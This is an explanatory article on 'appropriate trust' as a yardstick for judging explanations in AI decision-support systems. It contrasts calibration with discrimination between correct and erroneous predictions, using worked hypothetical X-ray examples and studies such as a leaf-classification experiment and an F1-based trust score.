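# Appropriate trust as a criterion for judging explanations of AI decision support

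## What appropriate trust is and why explanations are judged by it

Appropriate trust is trust in an automated system that fits what the system deserves. The term is mostly used for decision-support systems, which give a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. That person can go wrong by following bad advice or ignoring good advice, and appropriate trust should guard against both. Many systems now show an explanation beside the advice. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that builds such explanations, often judge an explanation by whether it gives users appropriate trust. They agree far more on this aim than on what it means for trust to fit what a system deserves.

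### Predictions, accuracy and explanations

A hypothetical model examines wrist X-rays and gives one of two answers, fracture or no fracture. Each answer is called a prediction, which in this field means any output a model gives for a case, whether or not it concerns the future. To test the model, its developers run it on 100 X-rays for which they already know the right answer, called the ground truth, from a source such as a later and better scan. The model's predictions match the ground truth in 80 of the 100 cases, so its accuracy is 80%. The other 20 predictions are erroneous, and nothing on the doctor's screen identifies them. Because each case has only two options, a doctor who rejects a prediction chooses the other answer, which is right if the prediction was erroneous and wrong if it was correct.

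The most accurate models are often opaque, meaning that even an expert cannot see from their inner workings why they gave a particular answer. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction that a separate method produces afterwards. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) describes how such a method uses the model's output to build a simpler model of how the features of the case relate to the prediction. Users see the result as highlighted pixels or words, or as a chart of the features that mattered most. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree, though post-hoc methods work on those too.

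In the X-ray example, the explanation might be a coloured patch over part of the image. If the patch covers a break in the bone, the doctor has some reason to accept the prediction of "fracture". If it covers a printed label in the corner of the film, the doctor has a reason to doubt the prediction, however confident it looks. Explanations ought to help in roughly this way, but this depends on the doctor noticing what the patch covers and understanding what that implies about the prediction.

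### Trust, reliance and what the trust is in

Trust is the attitude or belief that the system will serve the user well under uncertainty. Reliance is what the user does with the system's advice. In an influential review, *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude that affects reliance, which leaves room for other influences. For example, a doctor at the end of a night shift may accept predictions they don't much believe in because checking takes effort, and a very self-assured doctor may overrule a model they think highly of.

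Experiments have shown that people's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that encodes specialist knowledge as rules. The information helped people judge how reliable the system was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The intervention would have looked successful if measured only by questionnaire, and nearly useless if measured only by a log of decisions. Mehrotra and colleagues find that researchers still confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance.

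Trust in a model as a whole is different from trust in a single prediction. A doctor may correctly believe that the X-ray model is right about four times in five and still not know whether it is right about the wrist on the screen. The accuracy figure gives the doctor no reason to reject one prediction rather than another, because it applies equally to all of them. To decide which predictions to reject, the doctor needs something that varies from case to case: their own reading of the X-ray, a confidence score, or an explanation of the single prediction.

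### Origins in research on automation

Concern about inappropriate trust predates present-day AI. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, interest in computer-based decision aids surged in the early 1980s, and early studies found that people accepted plainly incorrect or irrelevant advice. Some operators made the opposite mistake and disregarded what their control systems showed them, and investigators counted this among the causes of several accidents.

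In 1987 Bonnie Muir published *Trust between humans and machines, and the design of decision aids*, which researchers still cite, for instance in *How Much Trust is Enough* (2026). Muir wanted trust to be calibrated, meaning that users think a system is as reliable as it actually is. Muir recommended that designers make a system's trustworthiness easier to perceive, by training users in how it works and making its decisions more transparent. Designers should also state how reliable the system is, so that users hold it to a realistic standard, and give users clearly greater authority than the system over who does what. Finally, they should identify users' mistaken beliefs about the system and correct them in training. The recommendation about transparency is already an argument for explanations, and its purpose was to make trust accurate, which includes lowering users' trust in a poor system.

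Definitions of trust calibration had begun to diverge by 1994. That year, Bauhs and Cooke described it as a relation between the user's *reliance* and the system's reliability, while Lee and Moray described it as a correspondence between the person's *trust* and the automation's capability. The wording is similar, but researchers need to observe what people do to apply the first definition and ask what they think to apply the second.

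Parasuraman and Riley named the two failures in a 1997 article on how people use automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the system properly or can bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and is commonly caused by false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley trace many false alarms to designers who set a detector's sensitivity without considering how rare the event it detects is. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and a detector catches every fault but also sounds in 5% of the checks where there is none. In 1,000 checks it will sound about 51 times, and about 50 of those alarms will be false. It is reasonable for an operator to learn from this to ignore the detector, but the operator will then miss the real fault. So reducing disuse may require changing the detector's design rather than the operator's attitude.

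Lee and See treat misuse and disuse as two kinds of inappropriate reliance. A doctor misuses the X-ray model by accepting one of its 20 wrong predictions and disuses it by rejecting one of its 80 correct ones. The corresponding attitudes are overtrust and undertrust. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) applies the same distinction to automated driving, where a distrustful driver keeps hold of the wheel even though the car could drive more safely and efficiently, while an overtrusting driver endangers everybody on the road.

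### The DARPA programme

Appropriate trust became central to explainable AI through a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA asked for models and explanation techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. One intended user was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm that sifts large amounts of data. Because the algorithm produces many false alarms, the analyst needs to know why it picked particular items in order to decide which deserve more work and which to report as evidence.

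Work on DARPA's explainable AI program began in May 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. In their 2019 progress report, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha grant that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient, but hold that an explanation's effectiveness has to be assessed by how it helps people, which requires experiments with users. In the planned experiments, people would do a task with explanations, without them, with partial ones, and with an ordinary system that could not explain itself.

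The programme's framework for these experiments listed several things to measure. One was satisfaction, measured by users' ratings of how clear and useful the explanation was. Another was the user's mental model, or working picture of how the system behaves, which an experimenter can probe by asking the user to predict what the system will do next. The framework separated understanding of individual decisions from understanding of the overall model, much as trust in one prediction differs from trust in the model. It also listed task performance, appropriate trust, future use and, for extra credit, the ability to spot and correct the system's errors.

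Satisfaction and appropriate trust were thus separate entries from the start, but how to measure appropriate trust had not been settled. DARPA called measuring explanation effectiveness "a research challenge in its own right" and asked the developers to propose their own measurement schemes for the first phase.

### The case for appropriate trust over satisfaction

By 2022 there were many such schemes, and Löfström and colleagues surveyed existing surveys (a meta-survey) to find which criteria would let researchers compare explanation methods. They searched for the keywords "explanation method" and "trust" and found 250 articles. After reading the abstracts, they dropped 214 that did not deal with evaluating explanations, and of the remaining 36 they kept the nine that were surveys. They found three more surveys in the reference lists of those nine, and another three through articles citing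 the surveys. The total of fifteen matches the abstract and the paper's list of surveys, although the description of the last step gives fourteen, presumably by mistake. The fifteen surveys cover between 739 and 2,750 articles, depending on how much they overlap.

Löfström and colleagues collected every measurable criterion from these surveys and merged those with similar definitions, which left eleven groups. They assigned each group to one of three aspects of quality: the underlying model, the explanation, or the user. The last column below shows the number of sources they list for each group, including a few from outside the fifteen surveys.

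| Aspect | Group of criteria | What it measures | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Performance | How often the model is correct | 11 |
| Model | Fairness and bias | Whether predictions discriminate against protected groups | 9 |
| Model | Privacy | Whether the model protects sensitive information | 4 |
| Model | Reliability | How much small changes in the input alter the prediction | 4 |
| Explanation | Fidelity | How accurately the explanation mirrors the model | 7 |
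| Explanation | Identity | Whether identical cases get identical explanations | 1 |
| Explanation | Separability | Whether different cases get different explanations | 1 |
| Explanation | Novelty | Whether the case lies far from the training data | 1 |
| Explanation | Representativeness | How many cases the explanation covers | 1 |
| User | Appropriate trust | How well users distinguish correct from erroneous predictions and act on it | 12 |
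| User | Explanation satisfaction | How far users feel they understand the system and its explanations | 10 |

Löfström and colleagues report that more than half of the surveys named four of these groups as necessary: performance, appropriate trust, explanation satisfaction and fidelity. The counts do not quite match this, since fidelity has only seven of the fifteen sources, while fairness and bias, which is not among the four, has nine.

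The top ranking of appropriate trust also deserves somewhat less weight. Its row combines surveys that use the terms "calibrated trust", "reliance" or simply "trust", so the twelve sources do not all support a single definition. Löfström and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping may have affected the numbers. In addition, 112 of the original 250 articles came from a search for the word "trust", which was bound to favour surveys that discuss it. The tally shows that researchers care about trust when they evaluate explanations, but it is weak evidence that they agree on appropriate trust in particular.

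The argument about satisfaction is better than the tally it accompanies. Researchers usually measure satisfaction by asking users to rate how much they agree that, for instance, they understood the explanation and found it relevant. Löfström and colleagues object that such studies often involve few participants from one selected group, and that the ratings measure how users experienced an explanation, not how they acted on it. A method can please users, arouse their curiosity and raise their trust without making them better at noticing errors.

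The explanations that doctors rate highest may not be the ones that lead to the best decisions. Suppose the X-ray model makes 100 predictions, of which 80 are correct. Doctors who see explanations from method A rate them 6 out of 7 and accept all 100 predictions, so they make 20 wrong decisions. Doctors who see explanations from method B find them harder to follow and rate them 4 out of 7, but they accept 78 of the correct predictions and reject 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make only 7 wrong decisions. A researcher who relied on the ratings would recommend method A.

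Löfström and colleagues therefore propose to measure what users do. On their account, curiosity, expectation and similar subjective reactions belong to the user's mental model, and satisfaction and appropriate trust are both outcomes of that model. Users report their satisfaction, but appropriate trust shows in their decisions, because a user with a good mental model should accept correct predictions and reject erroneous ones. Researchers can score those decisions against the ground truth. Löfström and colleagues still consider satisfaction ratings important and useful for refining a single method, but they recommend appropriate trust for comparing methods.

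An outcome measure makes it possible to compare explanations, but it doesn't ensure that the comparison is fair. If one team tests its explanations on a model that is right in 95 of 100 cases and another uses a model that is right in 80, the difference in users' decisions may be due more to the models than to the explanations. Differences in the users' own skill can have the same effect. A fair comparison needs the same model, the same cases and similar users. Even then, it can only rank the explanations, because Löfström and colleagues found no threshold in any survey for how much appropriate trust is enough.

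Their proposal also leaves open what researchers should score. Löfström and colleagues define appropriate trust as the user's ability to distinguish correct from erroneous predictions, but they also write that users should not trust a model beyond its accuracy, which is a different standard. The literature contains four main views. The first is that trust should match the model's accuracy, so a doctor should trust the X-ray model about 80%. The second is that trust is appropriate when users show discrimination, the ability to tell the 80 correct predictions from the 20 erroneous ones case by case. The third is about reliance, and researchers compare the user's final decision with the one they made before seeing the advice to judge whether they were right to change it or keep it. The fourth is that trust is a belief, and is appropriate only if the user has good grounds for it, however well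 the decisions turn out.

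## The view that trust should match the model's accuracy

The oldest of the four views is that trust should match the model's record. Muir asked designers to aim for this match, called calibration, in 1987. By this standard, the right level of trust in the X-ray model is about 80%. According to *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, later writers used both "warranted" and "appropriate" trust for the same idea, that a person's belief about how trustworthy a system is should match how trustworthy it actually is.

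### The case for calibration

Total trust means accepting every prediction a model makes. Löfström and colleagues argue that it is adequate only for a model that is always right. They call it misuse with any other model, so they say users should not trust a model beyond its accuracy. Trusting a model less than its accuracy warrants is also a mistake, since the user then gives up advice that is usually correct.

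Under this standard, trust can be too high or too low, so researchers can't count every rise in trust as a success. Suppose doctors who see no explanations believe that the X-ray model is right 65% of the time, and doctors who see explanations believe that it is right 80% of the time. The explanations have helped with this model. If the model were right only 60% of the time, the same rise would have turned a small overestimate into a large one.

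Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, applied this reasoning when they chose studies for their review. They excluded any study that compared trust with and without an explanation but gave no information about the system's abilities, because nobody could judge whether an increase in trust was appropriate. They kept 96 of more than 1,000 papers. Only two came from medicine, partly because many health care papers aimed to raise users' trust regardless of what the system could do.

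Calibrated trust is also useful before the model has made any predictions. If an X-ray model is right 80% of the time but a hospital believes it is right 95% of the time, the hospital will plan for five errors in every 100 patients when it should plan for 20. With an accurate belief, it could arrange enough second readings even without knowing which predictions will be wrong. Overall reliability matters even more to some other users. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people who delegate a task, such as driving, can't pick and choose among the system's decisions as a doctor can. They have to accept or reject the system as a whole, so they most need to know how reliable it is overall.

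### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three ways trust can fit or fail to fit a system. One is calibration, which they show on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. A doctor's trust lies above it if she believes the X-ray model is right 95% of the time but it is right less often.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes different levels of capability. Suppose a hospital has three models that are right in 60%, 80% and 95% of cases, and a doctor believes they are right in 75%, 78% and 80%. The doctor's beliefs are almost exactly correct on average, but they span only five percentage points, while the models' accuracy spans 35. The doctor therefore overtrusts the worst model, undertrusts the best one and has little reason to prefer one to another.

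Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular time. Functional specificity concerns the parts. Suppose that 70 of the 100 X-rays are of adults, on which the model is right 63 times, and 30 are of children, on which it is right 17 times. Its overall accuracy is still 80%, but it is right 90% of the time for adults and 57% for children. A doctor with high functional specificity trusts the model with adults and is wary of it with children, whose growth plates can look like breaks. Temporal specificity concerns changes over time. If a fault in the scanner lowers the model's accuracy for a week, the doctor's trust should fall that week and recover after the repair.

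Specificity makes the view more demanding than "trust it 80%", because the right level of trust depends on the kind of case and the conditions. It also gives explanations a role. If the coloured patch on children's X-rays keeps covering the growth plate, a doctor can work out that the model is weak on children without waiting for enough errors to show it. Specificity at the level of a single X-ray becomes the ability to tell correct predictions from erroneous ones, which other researchers treat as the whole of appropriate trust.

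### How researchers measure calibration

Most of the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed vary a system's reliability and check whether trust changes with it. In one, participants worked with a system that was 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants in these studies usually rate their trust on a questionnaire, or sometimes in answer to a single question. If people with the more reliable system report more trust, the researchers conclude that trust is calibrated.

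The trouble is that this result is only relative. Suppose doctors rate their trust at 5 out of 7 for a model that is right 80% of the time and at 4 out of 7 for one that is right 60% of the time. They have the order right, but they may still be overtrusting both models, or undertrusting both. A 5 out of 7 can't be converted into a percentage to find out. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, while counting steps up from the lowest answer gives four out of six, or 67%. Neither figure is the doctor's belief about accuracy, because nobody has fixed what accuracy a 5 stands for, and another doctor with exactly the same belief might answer 6. (Whether the questionnaires measure trust at all is a further question.)

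Some researchers calculate the correlation between trust and reliability instead. Wischnewski and colleagues prefer this to comparing groups, but a correlation doesn't reveal a constant error. If doctors believe that models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% are right 75%, 85% and 95% of the time, they overtrust each model by 15 percentage points, but the correlation is still 1.

Asking users to estimate the model's accuracy avoids the problem of units. If a doctor answers "90%" about the X-ray model, which is 80% accurate, the estimate is ten points too high, and a researcher can compare that error directly with another doctor's. But the accuracy a doctor has seen may differ from the model's overall accuracy. A doctor who has seen predictions for 20 patients should expect 16 to be correct, but could easily have seen 13 or 19 correct ones. An estimate of 65% or 95% would then match what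 the doctor saw, and a researcher who scored it against 80% would mistake chance variation for miscalibration.

A few studies leave out one side of the comparison. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* states that a direct assessment of calibration compares users' trust with independent evidence of the system's performance. However, the study had no measure of performance, so it asked users to judge whether their trust matched the system's performance. Their judgments can't replace the comparison, because people who overtrust a model generally believe that their trust is justified and would report good calibration.

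The remaining method is to look at behaviour. Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 papers that measured how far users departed from some ideal amount of reliance. In one of them, Jensen and colleagues asked people to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, checking each image themselves or handing it to an automated aid, and rewarded both speed and accuracy. The experimenters could calculate the best number of images to hand over from the aid's reliability and the rewards. Handing over more, say 18, might count as overtrust, and handing over fewer, say 10, as undertrust. This gives a definite standard, although reliance can reflect tiredness as well as trust. Because the standard depends on the rewards as well as the aid's reliability, the best share of images to hand over need not equal the aid's accuracy.

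### What moves users' trust

In the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, users given no special help generally trusted a system more when it was more reliable. But their resolution was often poor. Some studies found that users trusted weak systems too much and strong systems too little. When a system fell from perfect performance to 80%, users also judged it less reliable than a system that had been at 80% throughout. None of the 96 publications reported a field study, so these findings come from laboratory and online experiments.

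Trust also responds to events that carry no information about reliability. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports an experiment in which 75 people completed 40 trials of a memory task. In each trial, they picked out an image they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and then rated their trust in the aid. When the aid was wrong, trust fell further if the person's final answer was also wrong than if it was right. The aid had made the same mistake in either case, so trust based only on its accuracy should have fallen by the same amount.

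An explanation can push users' estimates away from the truth in a similar way. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students a simulated system that labelled pictures as cats or dogs. Each student reviewed 40 pictures, and the system labelled either 70% or 95% of them correctly. One group saw only the labels. Another also saw "strong" explanations, with red boxes marking features that people would use, such as eyes and ears. A third group saw the labels with "weak" explanations, with boxes over the background or a nondescript patch of fur. The experimenters drew the boxes by hand and first tested them on other people to check that the strong explanations made more sense than the weak ones.

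Nourani and colleagues measured perceived accuracy in two ways. They asked the students to predict whether the system would label each of 50 new pictures correctly, and took the share of "yes" answers as an indirect estimate. Then they asked directly for a percentage. On the indirect measure, students who had seen weak explanations gave significantly lower estimates than students in either of the other groups. On the direct question, they gave significantly lower estimates than students who had seen no explanations. Strong explanations didn't raise the estimates, which were already fairly accurate without any. In all groups, the students tended to rate the 70% system higher relative to its true accuracy than the 95% system, another sign of poor resolution.

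By the standard of calibration, the weak explanations did harm, because students who saw them judged the system's accuracy less correctly than others who saw the same number of correct labels. Their doubts may still have been reasonable, since 40 pictures are a small sample and a system that recognises cats by the grass behind them may well fail on new pictures. The experimenters had no real classifier whose later performance could test these doubts, so the study is stronger evidence that explanations influence perceived accuracy than that the students were wrong. It is also limited evidence about doctors, because it had only about ten students in each combination of accuracy and explanation, and telling cats from dogs is easy.

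Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish information about a system's performance, such as its reliability, from information about its process, such as an explanation of how it reached an answer. Users who see only process information have to infer performance from it, and some will do this better than others. A sentence on the screen stating that the X-ray model is right in 80 of 100 cases tells them the performance directly. If calibration were all that mattered, that sentence would compete strongly with any explanation and be much easier to provide. It might still fail to persuade users. Nourani and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Yin, Vaughan and Wallach in which the accuracy people observed affected their trust more than the accuracy the system reported.

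Better calibration does not necessarily lead to better decisions either. *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015) examines how calibration relates to performance on a task with an automated aid. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, the study varied the aid's reliability and measured trust sensitivity, or how much a user's trust changes when the reliability changes. Merritt and colleagues caution that very sensitive users may overreact. For example, if the X-ray model's accuracy fell from 80% to 75% and a doctor's trust fell from 80% to 40%, the doctor would be right to trust the model less, but might stop using it when it was still useful.

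Other results further weaken the link between trust and performance. In an experiment by Lee and Moray on a simulated juice-pasteurising plant, summarised by Wischnewski and colleagues, a chronic fault lowered operators' trust but not their performance, apparently because they worked harder to compensate. Lee and See describe a 1993 study of people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent people detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the less complacent. A general disposition to trust machines is different from overtrusting a particular one, but the result is a reason not to infer poor decisions from high trust.

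### Probability matching

So far "trust it 80%" has meant a belief. Löfström and colleagues also define trust as the degree to which the user agrees with the model, so someone who accepts every prediction has 100% trust. Under this definition, the rule that users shouldn't trust a model beyond its accuracy means the doctor should accept at most 80 of the 100 predictions, which is bad advice for a doctor who can't tell which ones are wrong.

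If a model is right on 80 of 100 predictions, a doctor who accepts all of them makes 80 right decisions. Now suppose the doctor accepts 80 predictions at random and reverses the other 20. About 80% of the accepted predictions are correct, which gives about 64 right decisions. About 20% of the reversed predictions were wrong, so reversing them gives about four more. The total is about 68, so matching the rate of acceptance to the model's accuracy produces about 12 fewer right decisions than accepting every prediction.

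This is no accident of the number 80. Let *p* be the model's accuracy and *q* the share of predictions that the user accepts, choosing at random. The expected share of right decisions is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

Each extra percentage point of acceptance changes the share of right decisions by (2*p* − 1) points, which is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time. The user therefore does best by accepting everything (*q* = 1). Matching acceptance to accuracy leads to fewer right decisions whenever the model's accuracy is between 50% and 100%, though the loss is smaller near either end of that range. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the user drops from 95 right decisions in 100 to between 90 and 91, and for one that is right 60% of the time, from 60 to 52.

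It doesn't help much either if the doctor reads the 20 X-rays afresh instead of reversing the predictions. A doctor who is right 70% of the time alone would get 14 of those 20 right, for a total of 78, which is still below 80. Rejecting predictions improves accuracy only when the doctor has some idea of which ones are wrong. Reversing them, for example, helps only if more than half of the reversed predictions are wrong, and only one in five predictions picked at random is.

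Psychologists use the term probability matching for predicting each outcome about as often as it occurs. In the textbook example, a light comes on at the left in 80% of trials and at the right in the other 20%, in an unpredictable order. Saying "left" every time gives the most correct guesses, but many people say "left" on about 80% of the trials. Users of an automated aid face much the same situation when nothing distinguishes its errors from its correct answers.

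In the study by Nourani and colleagues, students who had seen no explanations predicted that the system would fail on roughly the same share of new pictures as it had before. If they couldn't tell which pictures would cause trouble, they would have scored better by predicting success every time. With a system that is right 70% of the time, always predicting success would be correct on about 35 of 50 pictures, while predicting success on 70% of them would be correct on about 29. This evidence is only suggestive, because the students may have thought they could spot the difficult pictures, and the experimenters wanted an estimate rather than a high score. It does show how naturally people turn a belief about a rate into answers with the same rate. Advice to "trust the model 80%" could similarly encourage doctors to follow the model for 80% of patients and overrule it for the rest.

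### Calibration as a standard for beliefs

Defenders of calibration can reply that it was never a rule about how often to comply. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, define trust formally as a belief. If *x* is the user and *y* the system, then

*T*(*x*, *y*) = *B*ₓ(*TW*ᵧ),

where *TW*ᵧ is the system's trustworthiness and *B*ₓ is what the user believes about it. Trust is appropriate when the belief corresponds to the trustworthiness itself. A doctor who believes that the X-ray model is right 80% of the time, and accepts all 100 predictions because no better policy is available, meets this standard completely.

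The reply works, but it requires giving up part of the original argument. If total trust means accepting every prediction, it can be the best policy for a model that errs, and Löfström and colleagues are wrong to say that only a perfect model warrants it. Their claim is true if total trust means believing that the model is never wrong. Researchers who adopt the reply have to ask what a doctor believes about the model. They can't infer overtrust from a log showing that the doctor accepted every prediction, because the doctor may know exactly how accurate the model is.

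It also concedes that calibration can improve a great deal without changing any decision. Take a doctor who is right 70% of the time alone, who has no way of spotting the model's errors, and who simply uses whichever of the two seems more accurate. Believing that the model is right 80% of the time, the doctor follows it and makes 80 right decisions. Believing that it is right 99% of the time, the doctor also follows it and also makes 80. But if the doctor believes that it is right only 60% of the time, the doctor reads the X-rays alone and makes 70. An overestimate of 19 points has cost nothing, and an underestimate of 20 points has cost ten right decisions. What matters here is whether the error puts the model on the wrong side of the doctor's own accuracy. For a specialist who is right 90% of the time, the same 99% belief would be the costly one. (All of this treats the two kinds of wrong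 decision as equally bad, which a missed fracture and a needless plaster cast are not.)

Some studies of calibration already make this comparison. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada had participants look for potholes in a road, either by themselves or by using a drone's automatic inspection. In bad weather the automatic inspection became less reliable than the participants. An indicator showed the drop, but participants who received no further prompting kept relying on the drone, which the experimenters counted as overtrust. Prompts to reconsider helped people detect potholes in bad weather, most clearly when the prompt was verbal, although the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* makes a similar comparison in a face-matching experiment. Participants rated their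 trust in a face-recognition system and their confidence in themselves, both from 0 to 10, and the experimenters subtracted the second rating from the first. The result is still only a rating, but it concerns the user's actual choice between relying on the system and relying on themselves.

Even this comparison only helps the doctor choose between the model and unaided judgement for all cases at once. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) examines what happens when a model also supplies confidence scores that vary from case to case. Metacognitive sensitivity is the paper's term for how well those scores separate the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. The paper uses a mathematical model of the person's decision to derive conditions under which people make better decisions with a less accurate AI that has higher sensitivity than with a more accurate one. It then tests these predictions in an experiment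 with perceptual judgements.

A version of the X-ray example shows how this can happen. The original model is right on 80 of 100 X-rays and reports the same confidence every time. The doctor, who is right 70% of the time alone, does best by always following it, and makes 80 right decisions. A second model is right on only 75, but it reports high confidence on 60 X-rays, of which it gets 55 right, and low confidence on the other 40, of which it gets 20 right. The doctor follows the second model on the 60 and reads the 40 alone, getting 28 of them right if they are no harder than usual, for a total of 83 right decisions. A doctor who knew exactly how accurate both models were, but nothing else about them, would have chosen the original model and made three fewer right decisions.

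## The view that users should tell correct predictions from erroneous ones

If a doctor could pick out the X-ray model's 20 erroneous predictions, every decision would be right. Picking out even half would help, provided the doctor didn't also reject too many correct predictions. Many researchers hold that trust is appropriate when users have this ability, called discrimination, and act on it. Explanations have a larger role under this standard than under calibration, because stating the model's accuracy doesn't help users tell correct predictions from erroneous ones.

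### The binary test

Researchers usually measure discrimination with a binary test. They collect cases for which they know the ground truth and run the model on them. A participant then sees one case at a time, with the model's prediction and perhaps an explanation, and either accepts or rejects the prediction. Afterwards the researchers compare each answer with the ground truth. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, set out the four possible outcomes in a table:

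| | Recommendation correct | Recommendation incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| User follows it | Appropriate trust | Overtrust |
| User does not follow it | Undertrust | Appropriate trust |

A participant's score is the share of predictions they trust appropriately, by accepting a correct one or rejecting an erroneous one. Suppose a doctor accepts 66 of the X-ray model's 80 correct predictions and 4 of its 20 erroneous ones. The doctor scores 82% (66 correct predictions accepted and 16 erroneous ones rejected, out of 100), having undertrusted the model 14 times and overtrusted it 4 times. To test an explanation, researchers compare the scores of people who see it with those of people who see only the prediction.

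Yang and colleagues also define appropriate trust as the alignment between the system's perceived and actual performance. This is calibration, and a person can have it without being able to tell correct predictions from erroneous ones. A doctor who knows the X-ray model's accuracy and accepts every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but by the table overtrusts the model 20 times. Another doctor might wrongly think the model is right only 60% of the time, but would still do well by the table if they were good at spotting its mistakes. The experiment by Yang and colleagues measures trust as the table defines it.

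### An experiment with leaves

The participants were 33 staff members of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, about half of whom had a background in data analysis or machine learning. They played assistant botanists. In each trial they saw a leaf and a classifier's recommendation, for example that the leaf was hazel, and decided whether to follow it. There were ten kinds of leaf, which most people can compare by eye but can't name unaided. The classifier was 71% accurate.

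The explanations consisted of other leaves from the classifier's training data. An algorithm picked leaves that the classifier treated as similar to the one being identified, including some of other kinds. If a close neighbour looked much like the leaf but had a different name, the participant had a reason to doubt the recommendation. The experimenters arranged these examples in a grid, a tree or a network. They showed leaves either as greyscale photographs or as rose charts, which are circular diagrams of measured features such as elongation. Each type of picture also had a control condition with no explanation, which made eight conditions. Every participant completed all eight in two sessions of about 90 minutes, held on different days.

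Each condition had four practice trials and 27 main trials, and the recommendation was correct in 20 of the 27. The experimenters told participants beforehand that every classifier was right about 70% to 90% of the time. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and whether they had made a good decision. They also rated how comfortable they felt with each decision.

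Yang and colleagues report the effects as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. These are the values they give to illustrate their main comparisons:

| Comparison | Outcome | Cohen's *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation against none | Appropriate trust | 0.84 | 0.58 to 1.11 |
| Explanation against none | Overtrust | −1.01 | −1.66 to −0.42 |
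| Explanation against none | Comfort with the decision | 0.84 | 0.54 to 1.11 |
| Explanation against none, photographs only | Undertrust | −0.41 | −0.58 to −0.22 |
| Photographs against rose charts | Appropriate trust | 1.90 | 1.60 to 2.20 |

For rose charts, the effect of explanations on undertrust was inconclusive. The layout of the examples mattered much less than the type of picture. With photographs and an explanation, participants almost always made good decisions.

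Rose charts did worse even though they showed the features that the classifier used, probably because photographs let participants compare the leaf with labelled examples and identify it themselves. This is acceptable by the standard of discrimination, since a user can spot an error by knowing about either leaves or classifiers. But if so, the result is no evidence that the participants understood the classifier, and Yang and colleagues agree that the participants could not have understood how it worked.

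Two features of the design probably made the task easier than it would be at work. Participants got feedback within seconds, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn that a prediction was wrong, or never find out. The order of correct and incorrect recommendations was also the same in all eight conditions, although the leaves differed. The experimenters hoped they had kept the sequence short enough that nobody would memorise it.

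### The always-follow baseline

A participant who followed every recommendation without looking at the leaf would have made 20 good decisions out of 27, or 74%. This always-follow baseline equals the model's accuracy on the test cases. The best results in the leaf experiment were nearly perfect, far above 74%, so total trust can't explain them. Without the baseline, a reader could easily mistake 74% for a sign of fairly good judgement.

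In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that researchers still use a fragmented set of measures. Raees and Papangelis also argue that people who follow every suggestion from an accurate system may perform well but are merely complying with it.

The baseline also affects how to read overtrust scores. Yang and colleagues calculate overtrust as a share of all 27 trials, seven of which had an incorrect recommendation. A participant who missed every error would therefore have an overtrust score of just 26%.

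However, someone can fall below the baseline and still be able to tell correct predictions from erroneous ones. Suppose a doctor accepts 60 of the X-ray model's 80 correct predictions and 4 of its 20 erroneous ones. That makes 76 right judgements, four fewer than accepting every prediction would give. Yet the doctor accepted 75% of the correct predictions and only 20% of the erroneous ones, which suggests that the doctor can tell them apart quite well but rejects too many predictions.

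### User precision, recall and F1

Löfström (2023), in *On the Definition of Appropriate Trust*, proposes to score users in the way engineers score classifiers. A spam filter sorts e-mails into spam and other mail, and a user in a binary test sorts predictions into trusted and mistrusted ones. Löfström, who also led the 2022 meta-survey, names the four outcomes as follows:

- True trust (*Tt*): the user trusts a correct prediction.
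- False trust (*Ft*): the user trusts an erroneous prediction.
- True mistrust (*Tm*): the user mistrusts an erroneous prediction.
- False mistrust (*Fm*): the user mistrusts a correct prediction.

User precision is the share of trusted predictions that are correct. User recall is the share of correct predictions that the user trusts.

user precision = *Tt* / (*Tt* + *Ft*)

user recall = *Tt* / (*Tt* + *Fm*)

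Löfström defines misuse as low user precision and disuse as low user recall. Appropriate trust should avoid both, so she defines it as their harmonic mean, which engineers call the F1 score:

appropriate trust = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A user with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. A user therefore can't offset frequent misuse by avoiding disuse, or the reverse.

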